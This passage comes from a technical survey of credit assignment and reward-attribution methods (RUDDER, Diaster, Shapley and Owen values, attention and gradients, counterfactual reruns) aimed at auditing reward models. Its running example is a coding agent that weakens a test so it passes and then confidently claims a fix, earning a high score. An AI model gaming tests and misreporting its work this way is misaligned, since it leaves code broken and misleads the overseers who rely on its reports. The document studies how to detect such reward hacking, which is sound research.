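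To fix this, RUDDER feeds the network the changes between consecutive steps instead of full states. For Atari games, the input was the current frame and the pixel-by-pixel difference between two frames. The argument for using changes assumes that they are statistically independent, so that no change can store the effects of earlier ones. In the coding run they aren't, because the test result at step 5 follows from the edit at step 4. Requiring a prediction after every step should help more, since the network has to make one after step 4 without seeing step 5. But the network can only learn what a weakened test leads to if the training data contain enough examples.

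Auditors can check for late credit without knowing the right answer. They can take many runs in which the agent edited a test to weaken it, add up the prefix differences after the edit in each run, and average these sums across runs. With exact forecasts the average is zero, and a clearly positive average means that credit for the edit is arriving late. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the same quantity, the expected sum of later rewards, to measure how far a redistribution is from optimal.

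Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested whether redistribution helps agents learn by adding RUDDER to a standard training algorithm on 52 Atari games. Agents learned faster on 32 games and reached higher final scores on 29. In Bowling, where the score arrives only at the end, the redistributed reward went to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers also warned that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences and that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards. They processed the games in chunks of 500 frames.

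### Fitting the score as a sum

Other methods do without a forecast and fit the return directly as a sum of step rewards. They choose a reward function $\hat r$ that minimises the squared error over a collection of runs $\tau$ with returns $R(\tau)$:

$$\sum_\tau\Big(R(\tau)-\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, used a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, for $\hat r$. Each step's reward could depend only on that step and earlier ones. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) estimates the sum of step rewards from random samples of steps, so long runs take less computation. It suggests extending the idea to preference-based reward models, which also add up step rewards.

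Least squares measures something different from prefix differences. Suppose a learned reward gives 0.30 to runs whose tests fail and 0.90 to runs whose tests pass, whether the agent fixed the code or weakened the test. The best fit gives 0.60 to the passing result and nothing to weakening the test. This attributes the score correctly but doesn't show the edit's causal contribution, which is 0.60 for an agent that can't fix the bug. If every passing run in the data involved a weakened test, the edit and the passing result would always occur together, so any split of the 0.60 between them would fit equally well.

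*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diaster, a compromise between predicting whole runs and adding up single steps. Diaster cuts each run at a random point and trains a network $f$ so that its values for the two parts add up to the return. The reward for step $t$ is $f$ of the first $t$ steps minus $f$ of the first $t-1$. A second network averages these differences over the histories that lead to the same state. Diaster values a prefix by the share of the score earned so far, whereas RUDDER, which uses a similar subtraction, values it by a forecast of the final score. For the coding run, $f$ might give 0.20 to the first four steps and 0.70 to the last two.

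Diaster only learns to predict the return of whole runs when there are no cuts, and it becomes the least-squares sum when there is a cut after every step. One or five cuts worked best on four simulated robot tasks. Diaster outperformed RUDDER on all seven robot tasks in the main comparison, where runs lasted up to 1,000 steps.

Its shares still aren't unique. If the network can detect how far into the run a cut lies, it can divide the reward differently among the steps without changing any of the sums.

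*Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) reduces the ambiguity with a causal model. Its method, GRD, describes each state as a list of variables and learns which of them influence the reward, the next state or both. It fits the return as a sum of step rewards while penalising unnecessary causal links. Zhang and colleagues prove that the returns and observed states determine the step rewards under certain assumptions. For example, the reward must be the same function of the current state and action at every step, and no hidden variable may influence both a cause and its effect.

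The assumptions suit simulated robots. One robot, the Ant, has 111 state variables, and GRD learned to ignore nearly all of the 84 that are unused. In plots, GRD's step rewards followed the true rewards closely. The penalty on causal links still needed tuning. On a swimming task, the mean score after a million steps was 262 with a moderate penalty, but about 158 with no penalty or with one ten times as strong. Coding agents fit the assumptions less well because they see only part of their environment, a case that Zhang, Du and colleagues leave to future work.

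### Accurate returns with inaccurate step rewards

The methods so far all treat a good prediction of the return as a sign that the step rewards are good too. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption in environments with known true rewards for every step. In multiple-instance learning, a model is trained on labels for bags of items and must infer the labels of the individual items. Here each run was a bag, each step was an item, and the return was the bag's label.

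The tasks were *non-Markovian*, meaning that the reward depended on earlier events that the current state doesn't record. In four of them, an agent moved around a plane for 100 steps:

- **Timer:** a treasure zone costs 1 per step during the first half of the run and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone moves from side to side.
- **Key:** the treasure pays only if the agent has already collected a key.
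- **Charger:** the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

The fifth task was a version of the game Lunar Lander with runs of 500 steps. The lander had to spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off again and hover.

Early and colleagues compared four architectures. An *independent-step* network scores each step without memory and adds the scores. A *whole-run* LSTM reads the complete run and predicts only its return. To get step rewards from it, they applied its output layer to the memory after each step and took prefix differences. A *summing* LSTM outputs a reward at each step and learns from the error in their total. The *summing LSTM with a skip connection* also passes each step directly to the output layer, so its memory only has to track the past.

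Each cell gives the mean squared error on returns, then on step rewards. The Lunar Lander figures use separate scales, so they are comparable only within their column.

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-step | 130.8; 0.217 | 22.24; 0.068 | 7.764; 0.011 | 7.783; 0.025 | 2.297; 7.484 |
| Whole-run LSTM | 3.151; 101.8 | 13.04; 3.033 | 0.360; 0.010 | 0.689; 0.037 | 0.416; 120.2 |
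| Summing LSTM | 7.313; 0.263 | 11.13; 0.069 | 0.488; 0.002 | 0.628; 0.005 | 1.223; 9.336 |
| Summing LSTM with skip connection | 0.605; 0.073 | 5.307; 0.026 | 0.391; 0.001 | 0.125; 0.001 | 0.501; 7.365 |

On the Key task, the whole-run LSTM predicted returns best, but its error on step rewards was about ten times the best model's. That ratio is approximate because the table rounds to three decimal places, and the difference between the two lowest return errors, 0.360 and 0.391, is not statistically significant. On Lunar Lander, the LSTM again had the lowest return error, but its step error was 16 times the best model's. On Timer, it predicted returns far better than the independent-step network, but its step error was hundreds of times larger.

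Early and colleagues suggest that this happened because the whole-run LSTM never computed step rewards during training, so its output layer was never trained to produce sensible values for part of a run. RUDDER avoids this weakness by training its forecasts at every step. A reward model that has only scored complete transcripts may have the same problem as the whole-run LSTM when an auditor gives it truncated ones.

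The summing models did better even though returns alone don't determine how reward is split among steps. It probably helped that the researchers knew in advance that two numbers were enough to track the relevant past in each task, and limited the LSTMs' memory accordingly. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for a coding agent. The labels were also exact returns from a programmed reward rather than human judgements. When Early and colleagues swapped labels between runs to imitate human error, the skip-connection model held up fairly well. On every measure except Timer's step rewards, it stayed better than the independent-step network with clean labels until the noise level reached at least 30 percent.

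In Lunar Lander, agents trained on the learned rewards from any of the three LSTM models learned to collect the full reward for staying on the pad. Only those trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to hover, earning about 200 points for it at their peak, while the others earned almost nothing. One of the other two models had the lowest error on returns, yet its agents failed to learn half the task. Its predicted returns may still have been accurate, since erratic step rewards can make even a correct total hard to learn from. In Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the skip-connection model outperformed agents trained on the true reward, so an agent's performance is an unreliable measure of how accurate its reward is.

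Later work has relaxed the assumption that every step has its own reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, which cites Early and colleagues, studies rewards that belong to a sequence of actions, such as a manoeuvre by a self-driving car. This may suit coding agents, because it makes more sense to give a wrong fix, a weakened test and the passing result one shared reward than to score each separately.

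### Language models that propose the factors

More recent methods use language models to define the inputs to a step reward. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o a description of a task and had it write code that converts each state and action into a few meaningful factors. Its system, LaRe, checks that the code runs, then fits the return by least squares using only those factors. In a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, the code replaced 376 state variables with an average of five or six factors. These factors had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true step reward, compared with 0.20 for the raw variables.

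Agents trained on LaRe's rewards sometimes did better than agents trained on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to useful factors, such as stability, that LaRe includes and the true reward leaves out. This difference is a drawback in an audit, which is meant to find what the reward depends on. A language model asked to list the factors that ought to matter in a coding task might choose reproducing the bug, correcting the code and passing the tests. If the reward actually depended on a confident tone, no factor would represent it. The effect of tone would end up in the prediction error or in another factor that tends to accompany confidence.

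*Skill-Latent Rewards* (November 2026) combined this approach with RUDDER. A language model supplies the reward factors for steps labelled with subgoals, and an LSTM predicts their cumulative total and redistributes it over the run. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies redistribution to conversations. Each turn receives the change in a potential, which rises when, for example, the agent draws out a condition it needs for its plan. The last turn receives the outcome minus the credit already given, so its credit includes any error in valuing the earlier turns.

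*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) combines a score for each step's local quality with an estimate of how much the step contributed to the outcome. Developers can make the contributions roughly add up to the outcome by prompting for it or by rescaling them afterwards. But rescaling can make almost any set of numbers add up, so a matching total isn't evidence that the credit went to the right steps.

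## How can a fixed reward model be asked which steps it responded to?

An auditor with access to the reward model can test it directly, without training a second model on thousands of runs. They edit the transcript, score it again and measure how much the score changes, which gives a score attribution. Each remaining step keeps its recorded output, even if the auditor deleted the earlier step that caused that output.

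Several methods either work this way or estimate the result from the network's internals. In the table, the baseline is the score with all the steps under study blanked out.

| Method | How it works | Scoring calls for $N$ steps | Calls for 100 steps | What the parts add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes one step at a time | $N+1$ | 101 | No fixed total |
| Shapley values | Average a step's effect over every order of adding steps | $2^N$ | About $10^{30}$ | Full score minus baseline |
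| Owen values | Do the same, but keep grouped steps together | About $N^2$ with nested groups | About 10,000 | Full score minus baseline |
| Attention | Splits the score by the network's attention weights | 1 | 1 | Full score |
| Gradients | Estimate each deletion from the slope of the score | 1, plus a backward pass to find the slopes | 1, plus a backward pass | Full score minus baseline, roughly |

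### Deleting one step

Let $R(\tau)$ be the score of the transcript $\tau$, and $R(\tau_{-t})$ its score with step $t$ removed. The deletion value of the step is

$$D_t=R(\tau)-R(\tau_{-t}).$$

Suppose an auditor of the coding run always keeps steps 1 to 3 and tries every combination of step 4 (the weakened test), step 5 (the passing test output) and step 6 (the confident summary).

| Steps shown after 1 to 3 | Score |
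|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.30 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.55 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.30 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.85 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.90 |

Deleting step 4 from the full transcript lowers the score by 0.05, deleting step 5 lowers it by 0.60, and deleting step 6 lowers it by 0.35. These add up to 1.00, although the three steps together raise the score by only 0.70. Most of the excess comes from the interaction between steps 5 and 6. The summary adds 0.10 without the passing output and 0.35 with it, so deleting either step removes the extra 0.25, and the sum counts it twice. Repetition makes the sum too low instead. If the summary quoted the test output in full, deleting either copy might not change the score, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that test results don't affect it.

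The value of 0.05 for step 4 is worrying because it means the reward model hardly responds to the edit to the test. That edit is evidence against the run, so removing it should raise the transcript's score, and a sound reward model would give step 4 a clearly negative value.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the same idea to teams of agents. It masks one agent's part of a recorded trajectory, leaves the other agents' parts in place, and measures the change in task accuracy rather than in a learned score.

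### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with the double counting. It treats the steps as players who produce the score together and averages each player's effect over all the groups it could join. Let $P$ be the set of $N$ steps and $v(S)$ the score when the transcript shows only the steps in $S$. The value of step $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

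The fraction is the share of all orders in which the steps before step $i$ are exactly those in $S$. Three steps have six orders, and the table shows how much the score rises as each step is added.

| Order of adding the steps | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4, 6, 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5, 4, 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5, 6, 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
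| 6, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.025** | **0.45** | **0.225** |

The averages add up to 0.70, the full score of 0.90 minus the baseline of 0.20. Of that 0.70, the passing output accounts for 64 percent, the confident tone for 32 percent and the weakened test for under 4 percent. (The first row adds the steps in chronological order, which gives the prefix differences that *RED* (2024) takes from an unchanged reward model.)

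The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the parts add up to the total, steps with equal effects get equal shares, a step with no effect gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each step's value is the sum of its values in the separate games. These are fairness conditions, and splitting joint effects evenly is a convention. For example, the summary's 0.225 is the 0.10 it adds alone plus half of the 0.25 it produces jointly with the passing output. The table of eight scores is more informative than the three averages, so it is worth keeping when there are few enough steps to produce it.

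Because the auditor kept steps 1 to 3 in every version scored, these values don't show how the wrong fix at step 3 affected the score. Measuring the effects of all six steps would take 64 scores instead of eight.

### Owen values over groups of steps

Long runs have too many combinations of steps for an exact calculation, but averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate. The parts still add up exactly, because the increases within each order do, but 100 sampled orders of a 100-step run require about 10,000 scores.

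The Owen value reduces the work by putting the steps into groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains it as a Shapley value that counts only the orders in which the members of each group follow one another. If $M$ is the set of groups, $B_k$ the group that contains step $i$, and $Q$ all the steps in a selection $R$ of the other groups, the formula in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) is

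$$\Omega_i=\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{B_k\}}\;\sum_{T\subseteq B_k\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(Q\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q\cup T)}{|M|\,|B_k|\binom{|M|-1}{|R|}\binom{|B_k|-1}{|T|}}.$$

Other groups are included whole or left out, while the step's own group can be included in part. Nesting the groups saves the most computation. In a coding run, an auditor might first divide the transcript into diagnosis, editing and testing, then divide each phase into steps. *ShapBPT* (2026) credits the Partition Explainer in SHAP, a widely used software package, with pioneering this approach for images. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) puts the computation for its own version between $N^2$ and $N^3$. Even $N^2$ is a lot for agents, since scoring a 100,000-token transcript 10,000 times means processing a billion tokens.

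Grouping can also change the answer. If the auditor groups steps 4 and 5, the orders 4, 6, 5 and 5, 6, 4 are excluded, but the averages stay at 0.025, 0.45 and 0.225 because no effect in the example requires all three steps. Suppose a different reward model added 0.30 only when steps 4, 5 and 6 all appeared. The Shapley values would be 0.10 each, while the Owen values would be 0.075 each for steps 4 and 5 and 0.15 for the ungrouped summary. The two methods therefore don't always give the same solution, although *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that they provably do. They always coincide in two trivial groupings, with every step in one group or every step alone (*Dimensions of Power*, 2026).

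### Attention and gradients

The methods that need the least extra computation use numbers the network already computes. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes the last layer's attention weights at the point where the model produces its score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them to get weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1 over the response. Token $i$ then receives $\alpha_i R(\tau)$, and a step's share is the sum over its tokens.

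The parts add up to the score by construction, but they all have the same sign, so in a run that scores 0.90, attention could never show that a step counted against the agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Critics also point out that much of the processing happens before the last layer. In an example from *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attention method gave substantial credit to the full stop at the end of a film review and almost none to important words earlier in it.

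*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses attention over an agent's steps, but the attention weights come from a separate model that predicts future states. They indicate which steps matter for that prediction, not which steps a finished reward model responded to.

Gradient methods approximate deletion. The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers $\mathbf e_i$, and one backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to all of them. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate the effect of replacing token $i$ with an uninformative token, whose embedding is $\mathbf e_\varnothing$, as

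$$D_i\approx\nabla_{\mathbf e_i}R\cdot(\mathbf e_i-\mathbf e_\varnothing).$$

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector of zeros instead of $\mathbf e_\varnothing$ and applies the formula to the log-probability of a language model's verdict on a response.

Both estimates extend the slope in a straight line, which is accurate for small changes, but removing a token is not a small change. If the score were linear in each step, the gradient values for the coding run would equal the deletion values of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, and their sum would exceed 0.70 by the same amount. Slopes also shrink as a predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. A probability $p$ computed from a log-odds score changes with that score at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so every step in a run with a near-perfect score could look unimportant. Applying the method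 to the log-odds avoids this particular problem.

### Faster training is weak evidence of faithfulness

An attribution is *faithful* if it matches what the score depended on. Researchers designed most of these methods to speed up training and evaluated them mainly on how well the trained models performed.

SCAR (Cao et al.) uses Shapley values as rewards. The players are tokens in very short responses, phrases identified by a grammar parser in medium ones, and sentences in long ones. To score a subset of players, SCAR keeps them in place and replaces the rest with blanks. Using Owen values over the parser's hierarchy reduces the number of reward model calls from $2^N$ to about $N^2$ for $N$ players. SCAR sets the score of an empty response to zero, so the values add up to the full response's score. A real reward model may give blank text a nonzero score, as in the coding example.

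Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on positive film reviews of up to 24 tokens, summaries of 53 tokens and answers to instructions of up to 256 tokens. The average test reward was higher with SCAR than with a single reward at the end: 9.27 against 6.86 for reviews, 4.35 against 1.60 for summaries and 7.31 against 6.93 for instructions. A language-model judge preferred SCAR's output to that of ordinary training 61.2 percent of the time for summaries and 56.3 percent for answers. In single runs on the summaries, assigning reward to phrases worked about as well as assigning it to tokens, but took 7 GPU hours per thousand training steps instead of 48.

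Koo and colleagues scored individual tokens, replacing the ones they left out with a mask token. They computed both Shapley values and LIME scores. LIME fits a linear model to the reward model's scores for masked versions of a text. They turned the results into positive shares and searched for the best mixture of these shares and the original reward. In each of 25 trials, they trained the model on 80 examples with one mixture, then used the reward on validation data to choose the next mixture.

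On conversations about helpfulness, the mixture of Shapley values and LIME raised the average test reward from 5.94 to 6.58, but Shapley values without the search scored 5.91. On a second dataset, they lowered the win rate against the starting model from 57.6 to 53.8 percent. The search selected whatever mixture trained well, so the final weights don't show which tokens the reward model responded to.

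Training gains are weak evidence of faithfulness because even an uninformative split of the reward can produce them. Chan and colleagues included a control that divided the reward evenly over all tokens. In their dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with one reward at the end, 6.44 with the even split and 6.55 with attention. The even split achieved 0.66 of attention's 0.77 improvement, though it contains no information about which tokens mattered. Attention did beat the even split on all three of their tasks, so it may contain something useful. But when Cao and colleagues tried an even split on a similar dialogue task, it did worse than a single final reward, 6.17 against 6.93. Because the results vary this much, an auditor can't learn much from them about a particular transcript.

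The papers also prove that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged. As with RUDDER, this guarantee would still hold if the split credited the wrong steps.

Some adjustments that help training make an attribution less faithful. Both Koo and colleagues and Zhang, Lu and colleagues apply a softmax, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to add up to 1. A plain softmax would turn the Shapley values of the coding run into shares of 27, 41 and 33 percent. The weakened test would go from under 4 percent of the credit to more than a quarter, and even a step with a negative value would receive a positive share. Wu and colleagues use only the size of each token's effect, because keeping the sign lowered average accuracy on mathematics problems from 53.8 to 52.6 percent. But an auditor needs the sign to see whether a reward model penalised a weakened test.

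In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) weight tokens by how well the reward model's gradient aligns with the agent's next training update. This improved on a standard training method in all four settings they tested, but the weights depend on that update as well as on the reward model.

If the reward is misspecified, a faithful attribution might even be worse for training. In the coding run, the attribution gives 0.225 to the confident summary, and an agent trained on it would write more confident summaries.

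### Transcripts that could never have happened

The main objection to deletion and Shapley values is that they require the reward model to score texts unlike any it saw in training. Removing step 5 from the coding run leaves a transcript in which the agent edits a test, never runs it, and then announces that the tests confirm the fix. The score falls from 0.90 to 0.30. This could mean that the model rewards passing tests, that it penalized the unsupported claim, or that it scores unusual transcripts erratically. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) makes the same point about language models in general, whose behaviour may change because an input is unusual rather than because it has lost important information.

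*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) raises this objection to methods that score unfinished responses and presents SCAR as the solution. But SCAR also scores incomplete text, with blanks in place of the missing units. The SCAR paper lists as a limitation its assumption that a reward model can meaningfully score partial sequences.

One response is to choose a more neutral replacement. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) used the accuracy of text classifiers on edited inputs to measure how unfamiliar those inputs were. For models with ordinary training, it recommends hiding the removed tokens from the attention mechanism or replacing them with a mask token. Training the model on edited inputs made them much more familiar to it, whichever replacement was used. The drawback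 for an audit is that the retrained reward model is no longer the one that produced the score.

Which replacement is neutral depends on the model. Wu and colleagues compared four replacements in their gradient formula. A padding token gave an average accuracy of 53.8 percent, the mean of all embeddings 52.5, a vector of zeros 51.4, and a marker for the end of a response 50.3. Not dividing the reward within steps gave 50.6, slightly better than the end marker. They suggest that the marker makes the response look complete, and completeness is part of what the reward model scores. These are training results, but they show how much the choice of replacement can matter. An auditor should probably try several replacements and distrust any finding that appears with only one.

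The auditor can also rewrite the passage instead of removing it. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), an editor model wrote replacements for important tokens, and the resulting texts consistently stayed within the normal range for the models under test. Erasing or masking the tokens often produced texts outside that range for an instruction-tuned model. For step 5, the auditor could replace "All tests pass" with the output of an unrelated command. The test would then measure the effect of swapping one specific output for the other.

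Editing whole segments also helps, because a transcript missing a complete step usually makes more sense than one missing words from the middle of a command. When steps depend on each other, the auditor can remove them together. Without steps 5 and 6, the coding run stops after the edit to the test, as real runs sometimes do when they reach a limit. The score falls by 0.70, and no unsupported claim is left to complicate the result. However, this edit can't show how much of the drop came from the passing output and how much from the confident tone.

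A fluent edit can still describe events that could not have happened. When the auditor deletes the change to the test, the transcript still shows all tests passing, so the Shapley value of 0.025 can't measure step 4's causal contribution. Cao and colleagues note that, ideally, the agent's policy would fill in the missing parts of a response. *SAVOIR* (2026) moves toward this for conversations by calculating Shapley values for utterances from sampled continuations instead of blanked text.

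## What does rerunning the agent from a step add?

Editing a transcript changes what the reward model reads but leaves every later step as it was. Rerunning the agent replaces the later steps with what would have followed a different decision. This is how an auditor can measure a step's causal contribution:

1. Restore the situation just before the step, including the files and anything else that affects what happens next.
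2. Take the original action in one set of reruns and a chosen alternative, the *reference action*, in another.
3. Let the agent continue each rerun under a stated policy, usually its own.
4. Score the finished reruns with the reward model and compare the averages.

With $n$ reruns of each kind, the estimate for step $t$ is

$$\hat C_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat R_i(a_t)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat R_i(a'_t),$$

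where $\hat R_i(a_t)$ is the learned score of the $i$-th rerun with the original action and $\hat R_i(a'_t)$ the score of the $i$-th rerun with the reference action.

In the coding run, the agent weakened a test at step 4. Suppose the auditor restores the files as they were after step 3 and substitutes an honest edit that adds a second leap year to the test and still requires 29 February. The tests then fail at step 5, and the agent gives up and writes a subdued summary. These reruns score 0.20 on average. Reruns with the weakened test average 0.90, so step 4 contributes 0.70. The other methods gave much smaller values for the same step.

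| Method | Value of step 4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix difference | 0 | How much did the forecast of the final score change after the edit? |
| Deletion | 0.05 | How much does the score fall if the edit is missing from the finished transcript? |
| Shapley value | 0.025 | How much does the edit add to the score, averaged over the orders of showing steps 4 to 6? |
| Rerunning | 0.70 | How much lower would the score have been if the agent had made the honest edit? |

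The zero came from a forecast that reflected the edit's effect only when the tests passed. The deletion and Shapley values correctly measure what those methods define, and they are more useful alongside the 0.70 than alone. The text of the edit barely changes the reward model's output, but the edit leads to a passing result and a confident summary, which the model rewards heavily. An agent trained on this reward would therefore learn to weaken tests, even though the reward model does not favour weakened tests in themselves.

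The last step of a run has no later steps to rerun, so the causal contribution of the confident summary at that step is just the change in score when the auditor replaces it with another summary the agent could have written.

### The choice of alternative and policy

The 0.70 also depends on the agent. A stronger agent might fix the bug correctly after seeing the tests fail, and score 0.97. If that happens in three out of ten honest reruns, their average score rises to 0.43 and the contribution of weakening the test falls to 0.47. The contribution becomes negative once the agent fixes the bug in more than about 91 percent of the reruns, and reaches −0.07 if it always does. The reward model is the same in every case, so an audit with a very capable agent could miss a flaw in it that would badly mislead a weaker agent.

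The choice of reference action matters just as much. An auditor could draw it from the agent's own usual choices, which would make the contribution comparable to an exact prefix difference. But the contribution would then shrink as the agent came to weaken tests more often, just as a prefix difference does. If the reference is always the honest edit, the contribution stays at 0.70 however often the agent weakens tests, provided the way it continues after each edit doesn't change. A fixed reference seems better for finding out what a reward encourages.

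Reruns take a lot of compute. If scores vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten reruns of each kind give a standard error of about 0.13, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 72 of each. Checking every step of a 100-step run with ten reruns of each kind requires 2,000 partial runs, or roughly the work of 1,000 complete ones. An auditor would probably have to choose a few steps in advance, perhaps with the methods that need less compute.

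### When the data identify a contribution

Zhang gives a more general definition that makes all of these choices explicit. In simpler notation, it is

$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}_\rho[R\mid z_t,\,a_t]-\sum_{b}q(b)\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[R\mid z_t,\,b].$$

Here $R$ is the return of the finished run, $a_t$ is the original action, and $z_t$ is everything just before step $t$ that can affect the rest of the run. The reference can be a mixture of actions, where action $b$ has probability $q(b)$. The symbol $\rho$ covers the rest of the protocol: the policy after the step, the limit on the run's length, the reward model and the treatment of randomness.

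Zhang's first proposition gives the conditions under which the average difference in return between two rerun branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_t$. Both branches must start from the same restored state and follow the same protocol, and both actions must be possible in that state and have a consistent meaning. Whatever led the agent to its original choice is the same in both branches, so it can't explain a difference between them. Using the same random numbers in both branches can make the estimate more precise but doesn't change what it estimates.

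Comparing recorded runs requires stronger assumptions than rerunning the agent. If agents mostly weaken tests when a bug is hard, runs with a weakened test will differ from runs without one in difficulty as well as in the edit. Recorded runs identify the edit's contribution only if, among runs in the same situation, the agent's choice of action is unrelated to how each action would have turned out (*exchangeability*) and the agent sometimes takes each action (*positivity*).

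Without restored states or these assumptions, even the sign of a contribution can be impossible to determine. Zhang's second proposition proves this with a small example. A hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's action $A$ always equals $Z$, the recorded history is always the same and the reward is always 1. For instance, $Z$ might be a setting on a screenshot that the agent saw but the log didn't keep. The log shows two actions that each succeed every time, and it fits both of the following worlds:

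| Hidden variable | Action taken | Reward observed | World 1: reward for the other action | World 2: reward for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $Z=0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In World 1, action 1 always works and action 0 works only when $Z=0$. Choosing action 1 over action 0 therefore raises the reward by 1 in half the cases, for an average effect of +1/2. In World 2, action 0 always works and action 1 works only when $Z=1$, so the average effect is −1/2. Both worlds produce the same logs, so collecting more can't tell them apart. Rerunning from a restored case with $Z=1$ and taking action 0 can, because the reward is 0 in World 1 and 1 in World 2.

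"Restoring" a step can mean several things. Feeding the transcript back into the language model doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's internal state at that point, and even doing both doesn't restore the files, processes or web pages the agent was working on. Zhang recommends stating exactly what was restored, then repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results differ. An auditor should be wary of any contribution smaller than that difference. Of the 42 papers Zhang audited in full, 19 proposed a mechanism for dealing with limited replay.

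Zhang ranks evidence for credit in four tiers, from strongest to weakest: interventions on restored states, comparisons of logs under explicit assumptions, counterfactuals produced by a model, and predictions or other proxies. Most methods that avoid reruns belong to the lower tiers, but they can still help choose which steps to rerun.

### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses recorded runs. It compares how often the agent takes an action in some state with how often it turns out to have taken that action in runs that reached a particular outcome. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, turn this comparison into a contribution coefficient:

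$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{p^\pi(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1.$$

The denominator is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the numerator is the same probability among runs that later reach outcome $u$. The coefficient is positive if the action makes the outcome more likely and negative if the action makes the outcome less likely.

Suppose the coding agent weakens the test in 20 percent of runs and then always scores 0.90. In the other 80 percent, it finds the right fix a quarter of the time and also scores 0.90, and otherwise it scores 0.20. Overall, 40 percent of runs score 0.90, and half of those involve a weakened test. For a score of 0.90, the coefficient for weakening the test is 0.5/0.2 − 1 = 1.5, which means that score is 2.5 times as likely after this edit as on average. For a score of 0.20, the coefficient is −1, because that score never follows a weakened test.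 Multiplying each coefficient by its score and the frequency of that score, then adding the results, gives 0.42. This is the edit's causal contribution with the agent's usual behaviour as the reference, and it equals 0.90 minus the overall average of 0.48. The calculation needs no reruns, but its accuracy depends on the recorded state including everything relevant.

The choice of outcome is critical. Harutyunyan and colleagues credited actions for reaching particular future states. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this fails if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The later state then identifies the actions the agent took, so each of them gets a hindsight probability of 1 and the method reduces to REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm that credits each action with all the reward that follows it. Agent runs are an extreme case because a final state that includes the transcript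 lists every action.

COCOA, the method Meulemans and colleagues propose, instead credits actions for obtaining a reward, or for reaching the object that produced it. In one test, an agent has to pick up a key long before it reaches the door the key opens. COCOA still performed well as the distance increased, while the older method deteriorated. The environments were small enough to calculate the true gradients, meaning the exact changes to the policy that would raise its expected return. COCOA estimated these gradients more accurately than the older method did, which is more direct evidence of accurate credit than better performance would be.

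### Finding steps that could have been random

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) divides methods for finding the steps that mattered most in a run into those that use recorded runs and those that interact with the environment. EDGE (2021), which is in the first group, collects runs and fits a Gaussian process, a flexible type of regression, to relate states to final rewards. According to the survey, the accuracy of such methods depends heavily on which runs were collected, and they are limited in judging states missing from those runs.

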